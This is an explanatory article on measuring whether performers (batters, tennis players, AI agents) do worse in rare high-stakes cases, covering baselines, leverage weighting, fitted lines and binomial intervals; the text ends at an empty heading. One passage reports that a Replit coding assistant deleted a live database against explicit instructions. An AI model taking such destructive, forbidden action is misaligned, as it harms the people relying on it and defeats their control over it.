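# Measuring whether performance differs in high-stakes cases when such cases are few

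## What is a high-stakes performance gap, and what is it meant to show?

A high-stakes performance gap is the difference between how well a performer does when much depends on the outcome and how well they do otherwise. The performer can be a batter, a surgeon or an AI model. The belief that some baseball players hit best when it counts is probably as old as the game, according to *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?* (Cramer, 1977). Researchers now ask a similar question about language models. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave 12 models professional dilemmas in low-stakes and high-stakes versions.

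A high-stakes case is one whose outcome matters much more than usual, according to a rule the analyst fixed before seeing the results. All other cases are routine. Overall performance is the success rate, or average score, across all cases. The gap is performance in the high-stakes cases minus a baseline, so a negative gap means worse performance when the stakes are high. The baseline can be routine performance, overall performance or a prediction, and the choice changes the arithmetic somewhat.

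Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through software, to handle customer requests. The firm has decided in advance that a request is high-stakes if a mistake could cause a large, irreversible loss. The agent handles 1,900 of 2,000 routine requests correctly (95%) and 34 of 40 high-stakes requests (85%). With routine performance as the baseline, the gap is minus 10 percentage points. At its routine rate, the agent would have handled 38 of the 40 high-stakes requests correctly, so the gap amounts to four extra errors.

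A gap compares a performer with itself, so it is a poor measure of how good the performer is. Appelman's *Get to Know*, a short guide on the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, gives the example of a batter who hits .300 both overall and under pressure. He is a fine hitter with no gap. Likewise, a second invented agent that succeeds 70% of the time in both kinds of case has a gap of zero, but it would fail in 12 of the 40 serious requests, while the first agent failed in six. Anyone choosing between the two agents should look at their success rates. The gap is meant to show only whether a long routine record is a fair guide to the few cases that people worry about most.

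### Description, prediction and cause

Someone who reports a gap of minus 10 points may mean that the agent did worse in these cases (a description), that it will do worse in the next ones (a prediction), or that the stakes made it do worse (a causal claim). Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide data analysis into much the same tasks and argue that each has its own requirements for data and assumptions. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, make the stronger claim that success at one of these tasks does not establish success at another.

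The description is the easiest to support. It requires a rule for sorting the cases, accurate grading and a subtraction, and it holds even if some of the successes were lucky. Newman (2013), in *Clutch Hitting in the Major Leagues*, uses the example of David Freese, a baseball player whose timely hitting won him the most valuable player awards of two successive championship series in October 2011. Freese clearly hit well under pressure that month. Newman then asks a separate question, whether it would have been reasonable to expect the same of him later. When the cases are few, though, even the description depends heavily on how each one is graded. If a second reviewer decided that two of the agent's six failures were acceptable, its high-stakes rate would rise to 90% and the gap would halve.

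A prediction needs evidence that the difference will recur. Four extra errors might be bad luck, in which case the next 40 serious requests could go as well as the routine ones. The next requests must also resemble the earlier ones. Sosa and Betancourt note that an analyst can generally learn little about one set of data from error rates on another unless there is a defensible link between the two. If the firm lets its agent approve loans next year, a gap measured on this year's refunds may not apply to them.

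The causal claim is about how the agent would have handled the same 40 requests if little had depended on them, which nobody observed. Hernán and colleagues call this counterfactual prediction, meaning prediction of what would have happened if the world had been different. The firm can't read the answer directly from its records, because serious requests may also be longer, stranger or harder than routine ones, and any of these differences could cause the errors. Random assignment is the best remedy Hernán and colleagues know, because it lets an analyst estimate an average effect without detailed knowledge of the other causes. A firm can hardly assign real losses to its customers at random, but a tester can write two versions of a request that differ only in what is at stake.

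The three claims can be true or false separately. If the agent does worse on serious requests only because they are harder, and next year's are harder too, the prediction is true but the causal claim is false. The causal claim can also be true when the records contain no gap, since high stakes may impair the agent while the serious requests happen to be easy enough to offset the effect.

Which claim matters depends on what the firm wants to do. A sound prediction is enough to decide whether a human should take over the serious requests, but to repair the agent, the firm needs to know what causes the errors. Softening the language about consequences in the agent's instructions might help if high stakes impair it, but not if the requests are too hard for it. Hernán and colleagues give a medical parallel: a previous stay in hospital may predict death among heart patients, but that doesn't mean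 keeping them out of hospital would save lives. Sosa and Betancourt call the underlying mistake target substitution, where an analyst replaces a hard question with one that is easier to compute, such as the difference between two success rates.

Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go. A program can play out every alternative in such a system, so the distinction between prediction and cause loses its importance. An AI model under test partly fits this exception, since a tester can run it repeatedly on altered versions of a case. The behavior of the customers and institutions around a deployed model is harder to rerun.

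### Measured gaps and true gaps

The minus 10 points in the example is a measured gap. The true gap is what we would measure with unlimited cases of the same kind. No one ever observes the true gap, and a prediction is in effect a claim about it.

The standard error is how far a measured value typically falls from the true value by chance alone. For example, a fair coin has a true rate of 50% heads, but the share of heads is typically off by about 8 percentage points in 40 tosses and about 1 point in 2,000. The agent's two success rates also come from 40 and 2,000 cases, so most of the uncertainty in the gap between them comes from the 40.

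Measured gaps differ between performers, partly because their true gaps differ and partly by chance. Analysts call the first part signal and the second noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses these terms for tests of language models, where signal is the spread of different models' scores on one test and noise is the variation in a score during a single training run. For gaps, signal has to be defined a little more strictly, as the spread of true gaps only, because chance alone would spread out the measured gaps.

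Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of figures move together. At 1, the pairs of figures fall exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 they show no linear trend. Suppose an analyst measures the gaps of a hundred batters in two consecutive seasons. If the batters differ in some lasting way, those with high gaps in the first season should tend to have high gaps in the second, and the correlation should be positive. If the differences were luck, it should be close to zero. Cramer applied this test to batters from the 1969 and 1970 seasons, and analysts have argued over such tests ever since.

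Such a correlation can reveal only differences between performers. If pressure lowered every batter's performance by the same amount, the true gap would be negative for all of them, but the correlation would be zero because no batter would stand out from the rest. *Clutch Hitting Revisited* therefore examines separately whether major-league batting declines in critical situations at all. Similarly, whether AI models in general do worse when much is at stake is a separate question from whether a particular model does worse than its rivals in such cases.

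### Why baseball has the longest record

In baseball, a "clutch" moment is one that may decide a game, and a clutch hitter is a batter who supposedly does better in such moments than his usual hitting would suggest. For a long time, the evidence for clutch hitting consisted of memorable scenes. Brooks (1989), in *The Statistical Mirage of Clutch Hitting*, mentions the catcher Carlton Fisk, who owed his reputation as a clutch hitter to a single turn at bat in the 1975 World Series.

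The later work requires only a little knowledge of baseball. Two teams take turns to bat, normally over nine rounds called innings, and the team with more runs wins. The entry *Plate Appearance (PA)* in the Major League Baseball (MLB) glossary defines a plate appearance as one completed turn at bat, which is the natural unit for counting cases. The glossary's *Batting Average (AVG)* entry explains the best-known measure of success, which is hits divided by at-bats. At-bats are plate appearances minus certain kinds, chiefly walks, in which the pitcher throws so inaccurately that the batter is awarded first base. Fans write the average to three decimals, and the league as a whole has recently hit around .250, or one hit in four at-bats.

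The stakes vary greatly from one plate appearance to the next. A home run in the last inning by a team that already leads by six runs barely changes its chance of winning. Cramer cites an estimate that a famous home run by Bobby Thomson raised the New York Giants' chance of winning from 25% to 100%. A common way to identify high-stakes cases is to select those late in a close game. The Elias Sports Bureau, a statistics firm, created such a rule in 1985 to find out whether clutch hitters exist. According to MLB's entry *Late-inning Pressure Situation (LIPS)*, an at-bat qualifies in the seventh inning or later if the batter's team is tied, ahead by one run or behind by no more than three, or behind by four with runners on all three bases. The analyst Phil Birnbaum, whose work Newman describes, used nearly the same rule but left out at-bats by a team that was ahead. Both rules are reasonable,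 but they classify some at-bats differently.

Baseball is unusually well suited to this question. *The Communication of Baseball Statistics* says the sport has so many individual statistics partly because hitting is largely an individual act and the game is slow enough for someone to write everything down. The rules have also changed little enough for analysts to compare players across decades. There are also a great many players. In *A revised look at clutch hitting*, Mains (2018) could draw on 8,963 batter seasons of at least 500 plate appearances since the Second World War.

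Above all, the record is close to complete, which is rare in fields with high stakes. Retrosheet (2026), a volunteer organisation that collects accounts of old games, has play-by-play files for every American League and National League season from 1908 to 2025, although volunteers had to deduce some plays from partial sources. An analyst can therefore study every late and close plate appearance in a season, including the ones nobody remembers.

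### Why the question matters for AI

Developers usually summarise an AI model's performance as an average over many tasks. Most of these are routine, so the average barely reflects how the model performs in high-stakes cases, where an error does the most damage. The invented agent's overall success rate is 94.8%. It would be 93.1% if the agent had failed in all 40 high-stakes cases and 95.1% if it had succeeded in all 40, a difference of two percentage points.

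In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard measure of agent performance, the mean success rate, does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. They propose their own reliability score but leave safety out of it, because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1% and still average well.

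*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) accepts that picking the model with the best average is reasonable for many applications. It also warns that someone who wants a chemistry tutor may end up with a model that is strong on average across 57 subjects but weak in chemistry. The average works well when errors do roughly the same harm wherever they occur, but the harms people fear most from AI are not spread so evenly.

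Serious cases also seem to be a small part of what AI systems do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so the share that could do grave harm is presumably smaller still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and about 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, a random sample of 2,040 messages, as many as the invented agent's cases, would contain about one message of the first kind and most likely none of the second. A developer could test a model on such a sample and learn almost nothing about how it treats a person in crisis. Yet rare cases can still be numerous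 when a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

Because high-stakes cases are rare, even finding them is hard. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such conversations can shift its reported figures considerably. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 messages in a million come from people in crisis, and that a detector classifies 99% of messages correctly. It will flag 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 routine messages. A success rate over the flagged messages would therefore almost entirely measure routine performance.

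## How is the gap calculated?

### Subtracting one success rate from another

The simplest gap is the success rate in high-stakes cases, H, minus the success rate in routine cases, R:

gap from routine = H − R

For the invented agent this is −10 percentage points. An analyst who knows only the overall success rate, A, has to use that as the baseline, although it already includes the high-stakes cases. If those cases make up a share w of the total, then A = wH + (1 − w)R, and a little algebra gives

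gap from overall = H − A = (1 − w)(H − R)

The agent's 40 serious requests are about 2% of its 2,040 requests, so the gap between its performance on serious requests and its overall performance is 0.98 × (−10), or about −9.8 points.

When high-stakes cases are this rare, the two baselines give nearly the same answer. They diverge when such cases are common, and comparisons between performers are most misleading when w differs between them. Suppose two baseball pitchers both do 10 points worse in high-stakes situations than in routine ones. One usually starts games and meets such situations 10% of the time, while the other comes on late in close games and meets them 60% of the time. Their gaps from overall performance are −9 and −4 points, so the starter appears to cope worse with pressure even though both decline by the same amount.

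A single routine rate can also be the wrong baseline if the high-stakes cases are a different mixture of tasks. In tennis, one player serves throughout a game and usually wins it. A break point is a point that would give the game to the receiver. Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026), in *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, point out that a strong server plays most of his break points as the receiver, when he wins few points of any kind. They therefore compute a separate expectation for serving and receiving:

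pressure index = [B − (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂)] / (b₁ + b₂)

Here B is the number of break points the player won, b₁ and b₂ are the numbers he played while serving and receiving, and r₁ and r₂ are his success rates on other points in those two roles. A player who wins 70% of his other points when serving and 40% when receiving, and who plays 20 break points as server and 80 as receiver, should win 14 + 32 = 46 of those break points. If he does, his index is zero. But if he serves on half of his other points, he wins 55% of them, and subtracting that from his 46% on break points gives a gap of −9 percentage points.

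### Measuring the distance from a fitted line

One figure can be subtracted from the other only if both are in the same units, and Cramer's two measures of batting were not. The brothers E.G. and H.D. Mills created the first, Player Win Average. They used a computer to estimate a team's chance of winning in each of almost 8,000 game situations, and gave a player win or loss points for every play based on how much it changed that chance. The second, Batter Win Average, measured how many runs a batter's hitting was worth compared with an average batter's. The timing of the hits did not affect it, so a home run in a game that was already lost raised it as much as Bobby Thomson's did.

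Cramer fitted a straight line to predict one from the other:

Player Win Average = 1.37 × Batter Win Average + .484

A player's residual is his actual Player Win Average minus the one the line predicts from his Batter Win Average. Willie McCovey led the major leagues in both measures in 1969. His Batter Win Average was +.130, for which the line predicts a Player Win Average of .662. He actually had .677, so his residual was only +.015. He won games for his team mainly because he hit well in general.

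This was typical, since the line accounted for about 80% of the differences between players. The residuals ran from +.067 for Carlos May in 1969 to −.068 for Tito Fuentes in 1970. Cramer notes that a single home run as timely as Thomson's would add about .040 to an everyday player's season, which is more than half of the largest residual. He found no sign that the residuals carried over from one season to the next.

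In *Who Will Win It?*, Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis (2019) used the same method for soccer. They valued each goal by how much it raised the team's expected league points, then compared each scorer with the average for players who scored about as often. By that standard, Olivier Giroud's goals were worth more than expected and Neymar's were worth less.

The residuals from a fitted line average zero by construction, so, like the correlation between seasons, they can't reveal a decline that all performers share.

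The residual also includes anything that only one of the two measures counts. The Hardball Times' *A different way of measuring clutch* subtracts a batter's runs calculated regardless of situation from his runs calculated given the positions of the runners. The career leaders included Tim Raines and Rickey Henderson, who were famous for stealing bases. Readers pointed out that only the situational measure counted stolen bases, and the author agreed that this skewed the results. An early version had also favoured players from certain ballparks. Its scores had a year-to-year correlation of .26, which the author attributed to these two flaws and not to timely hitting.

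### How noise tilts the line

Even when the two measures match, chance errors in overall performance distort the fitted line. Suppose that every AI model's true success rate in serious cases is exactly 5 points below its true overall rate. No model is then unusually good or bad under high stakes, and a plot of the true rates would be a line with a slope of 1. The analyst, however, has only measured overall rates. The models with the highest measured rates are partly good and partly lucky, and their luck on routine cases doesn't help them on the serious ones. They therefore do less well on the serious cases than their measured overall rates suggest, while the models at the bottom do better. The fitted line comes out too flat:

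fitted slope = true slope × reliability of the overall measure

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences between performers. If it is 0.8, the slope falls from 1 to 0.8. A model whose true rate is 10 points above average should also be 10 points above average in the serious cases, but the line predicts only 8 on average. The model ends up with an expected residual of +2 points, and a model 10 points below average gets −2. In general, the amount of ordinary skill left in the residual is

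true slope × (1 − reliability) × true distance from the average

Good models would therefore seem to do better when the stakes are high. Because general skill lasts, the same pattern would appear in the next sample, and the analyst could mistake it for a lasting gap between high-stakes and ordinary performance.

A long overall record mostly solves the problem. If the true success rates of several agents have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 2 points, about 2,000 cases per agent give a reliability of roughly 0.94, but 200 cases give only about 0.62. The problem probably affected Cramer's line less than these figures suggest, because both of his measures came from the same plate appearances. A lucky hit raised a batter's score on both, so it moved him roughly along the line instead of away from it.

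### Weighting each case by its stakes

The gaps described so far use a measure of stakes only to sort cases into two groups or as part of a seasonal average. Baseball analysts now usually assign every plate appearance its own stakes weight, a number for how much it matters compared with an average one. They start from the team's chance of winning. In an example from Baseball-Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats*, a home team two runs behind in the third inning, with one out and runners on first and third base, has a 40% chance. A triple that brings both runners home raises the chance to 61%. The batter receives the difference, +0.21 wins, and the pitcher receives −0.21. A player's win probability added (WPA) is the sum of these changes over a season.

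WPA depends on how well a batter hits and also on how much is at stake when he does. To separate the two, analysts use the leverage index (LI), which the baseball analyst Tom Tango invented. As FanGraphs explains, one takes every possible result of the plate appearance, multiplies the size of the change it would make in the chance of winning by its probability, adds these up and divides by the average for all situations:

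leverage = expected size of the change in win probability / average expected size

Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning, and the next batter is equally likely to raise it to 70% or lower it to 50%. The expected size of the change is 10 points. If the average plate appearance has an expected change of 4 points, the leverage is 10/4, or 2.5. Average leverage is 1 by definition, and leverage reaches about 10 in the tensest moments.

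Tango's *Crucial Situations*, in The Hardball Times, stresses that leverage describes the situation and assumes average players. But a player can affect the leverage he faces next. When the pitcher Jonathan Papelbon protected a one-run lead in the last inning of a 2006 game, he faced his first batter at a leverage of 3.6. He got that batter out, which made the lead safer, and he faced the next two at 2.8 and 1.9. An ineffective pitcher would have created more high-leverage cases for himself.

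The weights also depend on the model used to estimate the chances of winning. Mishra (2026), in *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models*, computed leverage for every ball in 1,162 cricket innings from a model that was overconfident at both extremes. In one band of difficult positions, the batting side won 29% of the time, while the model estimated an 18% chance. Such errors carry over into the leverage of each ball.

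A batter who is equally good everywhere gains more WPA when each ball counts for more, so comparing WPA at high and low leverage is not enough to measure a gap. Mishra split careers at a leverage of 2 without correcting for this. M.S. Dhoni averaged −0.001 wins per ball below that threshold and +0.017 above it, while S.A. Yadav went from +0.003 to −0.010. Larger stakes alone can't explain either result, because they magnify gains and losses but don't turn one into the other. For most players, though, the comparison would be hard to interpret.

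### The Clutch statistic

FanGraphs corrects for leverage in its Clutch statistic. FanGraphs gives the formula as

Clutch = WPA / pLI − WPA/LI

where pLI is the player's average leverage. The notation is confusing, because WPA/LI is not a season's WPA divided by an average. Appelman, in *Pitcher Clutch & Other Updates*, explains that he divides the WPA of each play by the leverage of that play. The sum of the results shows roughly what the player's hitting would have been worth if every situation had mattered equally.

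The division by pLI is also needed. *examining the braves clutch performance* (2007) starts from a cruder statistic, WPA − WPA/LI, and splits it into opportunity and performance. For Andruw Jones of the Atlanta Braves, the crude figure was −0.298 wins. Jones had been hitting below average in situations with slightly more leverage than normal (1.07), and that combination alone accounts for −0.043. Only the remaining −0.255 reflects the timing of his hits. The FanGraphs formula removes the opportunity part by dividing by pLI, and gives him about −0.24.

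Some algebra shows what is left. Let Lᵢ be the leverage of appearance i, and let rᵢ be its leverage-neutral result, meaning its WPA divided by Lᵢ. The player has n appearances with a mean leverage of L̄. His WPA is then the sum of Lᵢrᵢ, and

Clutch = ΣLᵢrᵢ / L̄ − Σrᵢ

= Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)rᵢ / L̄

= n × Cov(L, r) / L̄

Cov(L, r) is the covariance of leverage and result, which is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if better results tend to come at higher leverage. A batter who does equally well at all levels of leverage has an expected Clutch of zero.

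In a hypothetical example, a batter has five plate appearances. Two are hits, each worth +0.05 wins at average leverage, and three are outs, each worth −0.03.

| Appearance | Leverage | Leverage-neutral result | WPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (out) | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.015 |
| 2 (hit) | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| 3 (out) | 1.0 | −0.03 | −0.030 |
| 4 (out) | 1.0 | −0.03 | −0.030 |
| 5 (hit) | 3.0 | +0.05 | +0.150 |
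| Mean or sum | 1.2 (mean) | +0.01 (sum) | +0.100 (sum) |

His Clutch is 0.100 / 1.2 − 0.01, or about +0.073 wins. The covariance is 0.0176, and 5 × 0.0176 / 1.2 gives the same answer. If the hit in his fifth appearance had come in the third instead, he would still have had two hits and three outs, but his Clutch would have been −0.06.

Real scores are larger because Clutch accumulates over a season. FanGraphs' *All About Clutch* gives the example of Pat Burrell, who had a WPA of 4.08, a pLI of 1.06 and a WPA/LI of 2.51. His Clutch was 4.08 / 1.06 − 2.51, or 1.34 wins. Most players finish a season between −1 and 1, and FanGraphs rates 2.0 as excellent. Since the score grows with n, a part-time player will usually have a smaller score than a regular with the same tendency.

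Even after dividing by leverage, results depend partly on the situation. When the home team bats with the bases loaded in a tied last inning, a walk and a home run both win the game, so they earn the same WPA. A batter whose value comes from home runs gains less from them there than he would early in the game, and may score below zero without hitting any worse. The division also fails when so little is at stake that leverage rounds to zero. Baseball-Reference found this in 1.4% of plays in 2008 and had to substitute an implied value.

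The same weighting works for the invented agent if the firm can say how much more a serious request matters than a routine one. If it counts 50 times as much, the weighted success rate is (1,900 + 50 × 34) / (2,000 + 50 × 40), or 90%, which is 4.8 points below the overall rate. With a weight of 1,000, the gap is −9.3 points, and it approaches the −9.8 points found by simple subtraction as the weight grows. Baseball analysts can calculate their weights from the chance of winning, but the firm would have to decide how many wrong refunds are as bad as one irreversible loss.

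### Fitting a slope

Tennis researchers have their own measure of stakes, which the statistician Carl Morris proposed in 1977. The importance of a point is the player's chance of winning the match if he wins the point, minus his chance if he loses it:

importance = P(win match | win point) − P(win match | lose point)

Kovalchik and Reid, in *Measuring Clutch Performance in Professional Tennis*, calculated the importance of points in men's best-of-five-set matches between equal opponents. The first point has an importance of 3%. If the server is behind by five games to four in the final set and faces a break point, losing the point loses the match and winning it leaves him with a 39% chance of winning the match, so the point's importance is 39%. Importance reaches 50% near the end of a tiebreak that decides the match.

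Since importance is a continuous number, an analyst can fit performance to it directly:

chance of success = a + b × importance

The slope b measures the gap. If it is −0.2, a player is 7.2 percentage points less likely to win a point with an importance of 39% than one with an importance of 3%. The least-squares slope equals the covariance of importance and success divided by the variance of importance. Clutch uses a similar covariance, but multiplies it by the number of cases and divides it by average leverage. The slope is a rate, so playing more points doesn't make it larger. *Performing best when it matters most* (González-Díaz, Gossner and Rogers, 2012) looks for this relationship between importance and success in each player and calls it critical ability.

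A single slope assumes that each increase in importance has the same effect, which may be wrong. In *Gender Differences in Performance in Competitive Environments*, Paserman (2006) fitted several shapes to professional players' errors. For women's unforced errors, a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) showed no clear relationship with importance, but a curve did. The curve rose until importance reached 11–13%, then turned down. Fewer than one point in 20 exceeds that level. Fitting only the straight line would have missed this pattern, though trying many shapes may turn up a pattern by luck.

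### The same arithmetic in AI and in testing

Machine learning researchers arrived at Cramer's construction for a different reason. They wanted to know which image classifiers cope best with photographs unlike those in the usual test. The difficulty was that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar images also tended to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fitted a line to the accuracies of standard models on the two kinds of data. They defined effective robustness as

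effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from familiar data

If the line predicts that a model will score 64% and it scores 67%, its effective robustness is +3 points. This is a residual, like Carlos May's +.067, but for unfamiliar images rather than high stakes.

Two later papers raised objections to the baseline. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers were comparing models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on images and captions from the web. ImageNet is familiar data only for the first group. Much of the web-trained models' apparent advantage disappeared when accuracy was predicted from several test sets that together covered all the models' training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues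 (2023) found datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data, so the line can slope downwards. Both objections apply to AI models under high stakes. A residual means little if the routine cases are familiar data for only some of the models, or if the line was fitted to models unlike the one being tested.

Educational testers ask a related question when they report a subscore, such as a pupil's result on the geometry items of a mathematics test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a criterion. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the pupil's true subscore better than the total score does. The comparison is between two numbers from 0 to 1, each the share of the variation in true subscores that one of the predictors accounts for:

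from the subscore: reliability of the subscore

from the total: (correlation of true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

High-stakes performance can be treated as a subscore of overall performance. Suppose that success rates over 40 serious cases have a reliability of 0.3, overall success rates have a reliability of 0.95, and the true rates have a correlation of 0.9 across models. The observed rates on serious cases then explain 30% of the variance in true high-stakes performance, while the observed overall rates explain 0.9² × 0.95, or 77%. The overall ranking is therefore a better guide to which model is best in serious cases than the results on those 40 cases. If the correlation were only 0.4, the overall rates would explain 15% of the variance, and the 40 serious cases would be the better guide. The argument for measuring high-stakes performance separately is thus strongest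 if models that do well overall often do badly in serious cases.

### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of scale matters most when success rates are near 100%. A model that succeeds in 99.5% of routine cases can improve by at most half a percentage point under high stakes, but it can fall much further. Analysts often use log-odds to avoid this asymmetry. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 10-point fall from 95% to 85% lowers the odds from 19 to 5.7 and the log-odds by 1.21, while a 10-point fall from 60% to 50% lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds by only 0.41.

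Switching from percentages to log-odds can reverse the sign of a gap measured against a predicted rate, though not the sign of a simple difference between two rates, since the higher rate also has the higher log-odds. Suppose the average model falls from 90% on routine cases to 80% on serious ones, and an unusually good model falls from 98% to 92%. On the percentage scale, the typical fall of 10 points would have taken the good model to 88%, so its gap is +4 points, which is better than expected. On the log-odds scale, the typical fall multiplies the odds by 4/9. This would have taken the good model from odds of 49 to about 21.8, or 95.6%, so its gap is −3.6 points, which is worse than expected.

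Log-odds are usually the more plausible basis for the prediction when success rates are close to 100%, because the predicted rate can never exceed 100%. Taori and colleagues fitted their line on the log-odds scale. But harm depends on the number of failures, so a firm deciding whether to use the good model should go back to percentages. The good model fails in 8% of serious cases, and the average model fails in 20%.

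### Where the cut-off lies

Any gap between two groups of cases also depends on the line that divides them. Baseball-Reference counts a play as high-leverage above 1.5, which includes about 20% of plays. FanGraphs sets the limit at 2.0, which includes about 10%. Consider an invented batter with 600 at-bats:

| Leverage | At-bats | Hits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 480 | 130 | .271 |
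| 1.5 to 2.0 | 60 | 24 | .400 |
| Above 2.0 | 60 | 12 | .200 |

With the cut-off at 1.5, he hits .300 in high-stakes cases and .271 in routine ones, a gap of +.029. Raising the cut-off to 2.0 changes the averages to .200 and .285, a gap of −.085, because his hits between 1.5 and 2.0 now count as routine instead of high-stakes.

A stricter cut-off isolates the cases that people care about most, but it leaves fewer cases to measure. Kovalchik and Reid tried a range of limits on the importance of a tennis point. When they weighted every point by its importance, the difference between winners and losers in the share of points won grew by 3.7 percentage points in men's matches. When they counted only points with an importance above 5%, it grew by 8.8 percentage points, but the estimates became less certain.

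Part of that increase follows from the rules of tennis. Martín and colleagues studied 166 Grand Slam matches in which the winner had won fewer than half of the points. When they counted every point that could end a game as crucial, the winners did half a percentage point better on crucial points than on ordinary ones. Under narrower definitions, the winners won 51.1% of the points that could end a set and 61.9% of those that could end the match, against 49.1% of ordinary points. The winner of a match always wins its last point, so a narrow definition gives the winners a positive gap even if pressure has no effect. Martín and colleagues therefore tested whether a player's pressure index from other seasons helped to predict the result.

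## How much of a gap can chance produce when the serious cases are few?

Suppose the invented agent's true success rate is 95% on both serious and routine requests. It would fail on two of 40 serious requests on average, but in any particular 40 it could easily fail on none or on four. If the result of one request doesn't affect the chance of failure on another, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of failures.

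| Failures in 40 | Measured gap (points) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 12.9% |
| 1 | +2.5 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 27.8% |
| 3 | −2.5 | 18.5% |
| 4 | −5 | 9.0% |
| 5 | −7.5 | 3.4% |
| 6 or more | −10 or worse | 1.4% |

Luck alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about 27% of the time. It would produce six or more failures, the number this agent had, only 1.4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a true gap, but it is fragile. If a second reviewer judged two of the six failures to be acceptable, four would remain, and luck produces four or more 14% of the time. And if the firm had tested 50 agents with no true gap, it would have had about an even chance of seeing six or more failures from at least one of them.

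These probabilities matter once the firm treats the 40 requests as a sample of the serious requests it might receive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same assumption about tests of language models. It treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen population, and the aim is to estimate the model's average score on that population.

### Why the smaller group dominates

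The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent cases is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a difference between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add up:

standard error of the gap = √[H(1 − H)/n₁ + R(1 − R)/n₂]

Here H and R are the success rates in high-stakes and routine cases, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of those cases. For the agent, the first term is 0.85 × 0.15/40, or 0.00319, and the second is 0.95 × 0.05/2,000, or 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of their sum, which is about 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The first term, from the 40 high-stakes cases, makes up more than 99% of the sum.

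More routine data would therefore barely help. Unlimited routine requests would reduce the standard error only from 5.67 to 5.65 points, and discarding nine-tenths of the firm's routine records would raise it only to 5.85. Grading 160 serious requests instead of 40 would roughly halve the standard error, to about 2.9 points.

The same formula applies to the invented batter whose gap changed sign when the cut-off for high leverage moved. His gap was +.029 (standard error .046) with the lower cut-off and −.085 (standard error .055) with the higher one. Both gaps are less than two standard errors from zero, so a batter with no true gap could easily have produced both.

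### Two intervals that disagree

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method extends the range 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured value. For the agent's gap, this gives −21.1 to +1.1 points, which includes zero. That seems to conflict with the table above, which shows that an agent with no gap would do this badly only 1.4% of the time.

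The conflict is easier to see in the high-stakes success rate alone. For 34 successes in 40, the textbook interval of 73.9% to 96.1% includes the routine rate of 95%, but Edwin Wilson's 1927 alternative, which runs from 70.9% to 92.9%, excludes it.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace the difference to the choice of standard error. The textbook method calculates one standard error from the measured rate and uses it everywhere. At 85%, it is 5.6 points, so a true rate of 95% is only 1.8 standard errors away. Wilson's method calculates a new standard error for every candidate rate p, and keeps the candidates that satisfy

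|0.85 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/40]

If the true rate were 95%, results would vary less, with a standard error of only 3.4 points. A measured rate of 85% would then be 2.9 standard errors too low, so Wilson's interval excludes 95%. The standard error grows as the candidate rate falls toward 50%, so the interval extends down to 71%. Its centre is about 82%, below the measured 85% and close to the rate one gets by adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the record.

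Wilson's interval is more reliable here than the textbook interval, judged by coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If an agent's true success rate is 95% and the sample is 40 cases, the coverage calculated from binomial probabilities is 87% for the textbook interval and 95% for Wilson's. Most of the textbook method's errors come from samples with no failures, where the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

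Brown and colleagues found that a larger sample doesn't always make the textbook interval more reliable. In one example, the true failure rate is 0.5%. The textbook 95% interval contains that rate in 94.5% of samples of 591 cases, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of the total. Their intervals reach just above 0.5% at 591 cases and end just below it at 592.

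For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. But the coverage of Wilson's interval can fall to about 84% at certain very low true failure rates, where a sample would contain only about 0.18 failures on average. With 40 cases, that is a failure rate of about 0.4%, and it isn't unusual to hope for a rate that low from an AI agent.

### Simulated tests of language models

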